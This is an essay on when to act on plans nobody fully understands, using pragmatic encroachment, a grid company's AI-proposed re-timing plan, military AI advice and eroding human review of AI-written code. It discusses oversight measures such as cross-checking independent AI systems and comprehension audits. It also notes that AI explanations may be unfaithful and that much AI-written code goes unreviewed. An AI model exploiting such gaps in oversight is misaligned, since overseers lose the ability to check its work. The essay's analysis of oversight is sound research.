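In an example by the Victorian mathematician William Clifford, a shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know* (Fantl and McGrath, 2014) compares the shipowner with a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. Fantl and McGrath argue that the visitor, who has nothing at stake, can know this from the placard, but that a shipowner with only the placard would not know it, because it is too little evidence to risk hundreds of lives on. This view, called *pragmatic encroachment*, implies that two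 people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because one of them has more to lose.

In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath set out the main argument that whether someone knows something depends partly on what is at stake. Suppose someone wants to deposit a check. If they know that the bank will be open on Saturday, they also know that coming back then is better than standing in line on Friday. People who know which option is best should take it. But if a missed deposit would be disastrous, they should not risk waiting. It follows that they do not know the bank will be open, even though someone with the same evidence and less at stake would. Jason Stanley reaches a similar view by another route. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley hold that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. That would explain why nobody should sell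 a lottery ticket for a cent on the grounds that it will lose, however likely that is.

Baron Reed replies that stakes change what people should do, but not what they know. In his example, a participant in a memory study gets a jelly bean for a correct answer, a horrible electric shock for a wrong one, and nothing for staying silent. Someone who remembers that Julius Caesar was born in 100 BC may know it and still sensibly say nothing. The threshold formula leads to the same choice without referring to knowledge. Reed adds that pragmatic encroachment has strange consequences, such as a gambler who would know who had won a game if they had bet less on it. In a later paper, *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment* (2019), Fantl and McGrath reluctantly accept such consequences because they think the alternative is that knowledge requires certainty.

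Gao (2017) gives counterexamples to any strict link between knowledge and action. For instance, scientists reasonably act on theories they believe are false but accurate enough for the purpose. The grid engineers do the same when they use a simplified model.

Both sides would tell the company not to re-time the whole region on evidence that justifies only a trial in one district. They disagree about what the engineers can truthfully say. If stakes affect knowledge, an engineer who can truthfully say "we know step 12 is safe" when planning a trial may be unable to say so when the directors are considering the whole region. On Reed's view, the engineer can still say it, but the statement no longer settles what the directors should do. The directors are better off asking for a probability and comparing it with the threshold.

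*Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013) similarly proposes counting a statement as practically certain if its probability is above a threshold set by the widest range of stakes involved. If the stakes are 99 to 1, the threshold is 0.99. The grid plan's stakes are 9 to 1 (a loss of 90 against a gain of 10), so its threshold is 0.9. Each of the 30 checked steps would then count as practically certain, although the chance that all 30 work is only about 74%.

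### Reasons to act and reasons to refuse

If the company rejects the plan, the region will keep having blackouts. The company may not fully understand its present settings either, since engineers probably chose them over decades for reasons nobody wrote down. A rule against acting without full understanding would also have kept lithium from patients and would ground airliners, which no single person fully understands.

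These examples support acting on good evidence of results, which the company mostly lacks. Doctors had seen lithium work in many patients, and every part of an airliner has an engineer who can explain it. The grid has also run on its present settings for years, while the plan has had one trial.

The strongest reason to refuse is that some harms cannot be undone, and the worst of these may come from the steps that nobody can explain. The engineers have presumably removed every fault they could recognize, so the remaining faults are more likely to be in steps they do not understand. If such a step goes wrong, they will not know where to look for the damage or how to limit it.

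Another risk grows over many decisions. If the company approves unexplained steps every year and nothing goes wrong, its engineers may stop asking what the steps are for and lose the ability to recognize a bad plan. A calculation about one plan leaves this risk out because each approval adds only a little to it.

Most of these objections are weaker when the company can reverse a step and keeps trying to explain it, so they justify strict conditions on acting but not a general ban.

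### A commander with no time for a trial

In war, a commander may have neither time to study a plan nor any way to test it. Hill and Blair (2025) open *Alien Oracles*, an article in War on the Rocks, with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march deep into enemy territory, abandon his supply lines and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI systems to propose equally baffling strategies. Commanders will then have to act on advice they do not understand, or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who uses AI.

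They do not think explanations will help much, because nobody can check during a battle whether an AI system's explanation is faithful. They propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems. If the answers agree, the commander can act, much as artillery crews fire only when separate calculations of the aim match. If the answers differ, people investigate why.

The threshold for action can be low here because refusing is also dangerous. If the conventional plan has a 30% chance of winning, and defeat would be equally bad under either plan, a commander should prefer any plan with a better chance, even if nobody can explain it. That chance is hard to estimate, though Sherman had served under Grant and trusted him. People remember Vicksburg because the plan worked, so it is weak evidence of how often baffling plans succeed.

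Agreement between AI systems is weaker evidence than agreement between artillery crews, who use well-tested physics and can see where their shells land. AI systems often make the same mistakes, as the comparison of 71 language models showed, and a campaign happens only once. Disagreement is a more useful signal, although two sound strategies can also differ. Hill and Blair say that trust should rest on experience, so armies would have to collect most of the evidence in exercises before a war. The grid company has less excuse for relying on agreement, because it has no enemy forcing it to hurry and can run real trials.

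### Acting on code that nobody has read

Software developers already face this decision. Scientific American reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. That doesn't show that people have stopped reading code, and Google says its engineers approve the code its AI writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) provides more direct evidence, quoting the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people there had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

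Wider studies are consistent with these individuals' remarks. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research on code repositories that found many changes written by AI agents receive no human review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents' code. Although 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, only 20% logged or audited what the agents did.

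Bodkin and colleagues also examined 2,135 public code repositories from organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% for changes with traceable AI use and by 54% for other changes. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the code may have needed fewer comments. The data cover only public projects, which may differ from the AI companies' internal work.

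*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that people should stop reviewing AI-written code because they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, so their approval provides no real assurance. It proposes that independent AI agents review the code instead, with people stepping in only when an agent is unsure or a change is especially risky. The paper overstates its case, since people in the experiments described earlier caught many errors. Bodkin and colleagues agree that approval without understanding is meaningless, but they want to restore that understanding, because nobody has shown that AI review is good enough to replace it.

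They propose a *comprehension audit*. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. The staff get little notice and may not use AI to answer. For every important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If they fail the audit, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until they can explain what they missed.

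The audits are spot checks. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A pilot with 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. The larger burden is probably the time staff would spend understanding work they now simply accept, along with any delayed releases. A company that adopted audits when its competitors did not could fall behind them.

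No AI company has tried these audits. If a pilot found no gaps, the staff might understand their work, or the auditors might have asked poor questions. A pass also would not show that the work is safe, because people can understand a design and still be wrong about it. But unlike tests of the output, an audit measures whether anyone can still object. The grid company could audit its engineers on the 30 steps they approved, though everyone already knows they would fail on the 4 unexplained steps.

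### What each precaution adds

Carrying out the plan in stages limits the loss and shows how the plan works at each scale. The company will learn more if the first districts are neighbors, because it can then see whether steps in one district interfere with steps in another. Although it can quickly restore a relay's old setting, doing so won't repair a transformer that has overheated for months.

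Each stage provides more evidence if the engineers first write down what they expect to happen. Suppose they are 70% confident in their model of the grid. They predict the current on a shared line so precisely that a correct model would be right 95% of the time and a flawed one 20%. If the prediction succeeds, their confidence should rise to 92%, and a second, independent success would raise it to 98%. A vague prediction that a flawed model would get right 90% of the time would raise their confidence only from 70% to 71%. Writing predictions down in advance also stops people from deciding afterward that they expected whatever happened.

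The company can also ask a second team, or an AI system from another developer, to predict how an unexplained delay will affect the current, without showing them the first system's answer. This can reveal mistakes in the calculation, but not errors in data that both analyses used.

A weaker plan that the engineers understand provides no evidence about the original, but it may make that evidence unnecessary. By using it, they give up whatever the stronger plan would have added, which could be a great deal if Yudkowsky is right that people cannot check the most powerful plans. For example, if the 4 unexplained steps have a 90% chance of preventing another 4 blackouts, they would prevent 3.6 blackouts on average. An increase of only 4 percentage points in the chance of a loss equivalent to 90 blackouts would cancel that benefit.

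### A decision about the grid

The company can now choose between carrying out all 40 steps across the region at once and introducing the other 36 in stages. The choice depends on four assumptions:

- The full plan would prevent 10 blackouts, and the 36 steps alone would prevent 6.
- A harmful failure would cost 90 if the whole region changed at once. In a staged start it would cost 10, because separate protective devices would contain it.
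- One failure in four would do harm, and the rest would have no effect.
- The engineers have simulated the 36 steps without the other 4, and their earlier estimates still hold.

The probabilities below come from the engineers' statement to the directors, reduced by 5% to allow for causes nobody has thought of. The table uses the higher of their two figures for the 40 steps and the lowest figure for the 36, to favor the full plan as much as the figures allow.

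| | All 40 steps, whole region | 36 steps, in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the plan works | 10 | 6 |
| Loss if it does harm | 90 | 10 |
| Chance that it works | 42% | 38% |
| Chance that it does harm | 15% | 16% |
| Highest acceptable chance of harm | 5% | 23% |

On these assumptions, the company should start the 36 steps in a small group of neighboring districts rather than carry out the full plan across the region. It should record predictions for every shared line and stop if the measurements fall outside the predicted range. Before each expansion, the engineers should calculate what would happen if all the participating districts needed the same line at once. The 4 unexplained steps can stay in the original trial district, where the engineers can change them one at a time to find out what they do.

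The decision would change if the protective devices could not contain a late failure. If half of the harmful failures appeared only after full adoption and cost 90 each, the average loss would be 50, and the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall below 5%. The company should then not expand beyond the first districts until the devices could contain late failures.

The decision would also change if the 36 steps prevented no blackouts without the other 4. The company would then have to consider introducing all 40 in stages, gaining 10 if the plan works and losing 10 if it fails. That would be worthwhile at the engineers' higher estimate but not at their lower one, which gives the full plan about a 3% chance of working. The company should keep its present settings in the other districts until it has a better estimate for the 4 steps.
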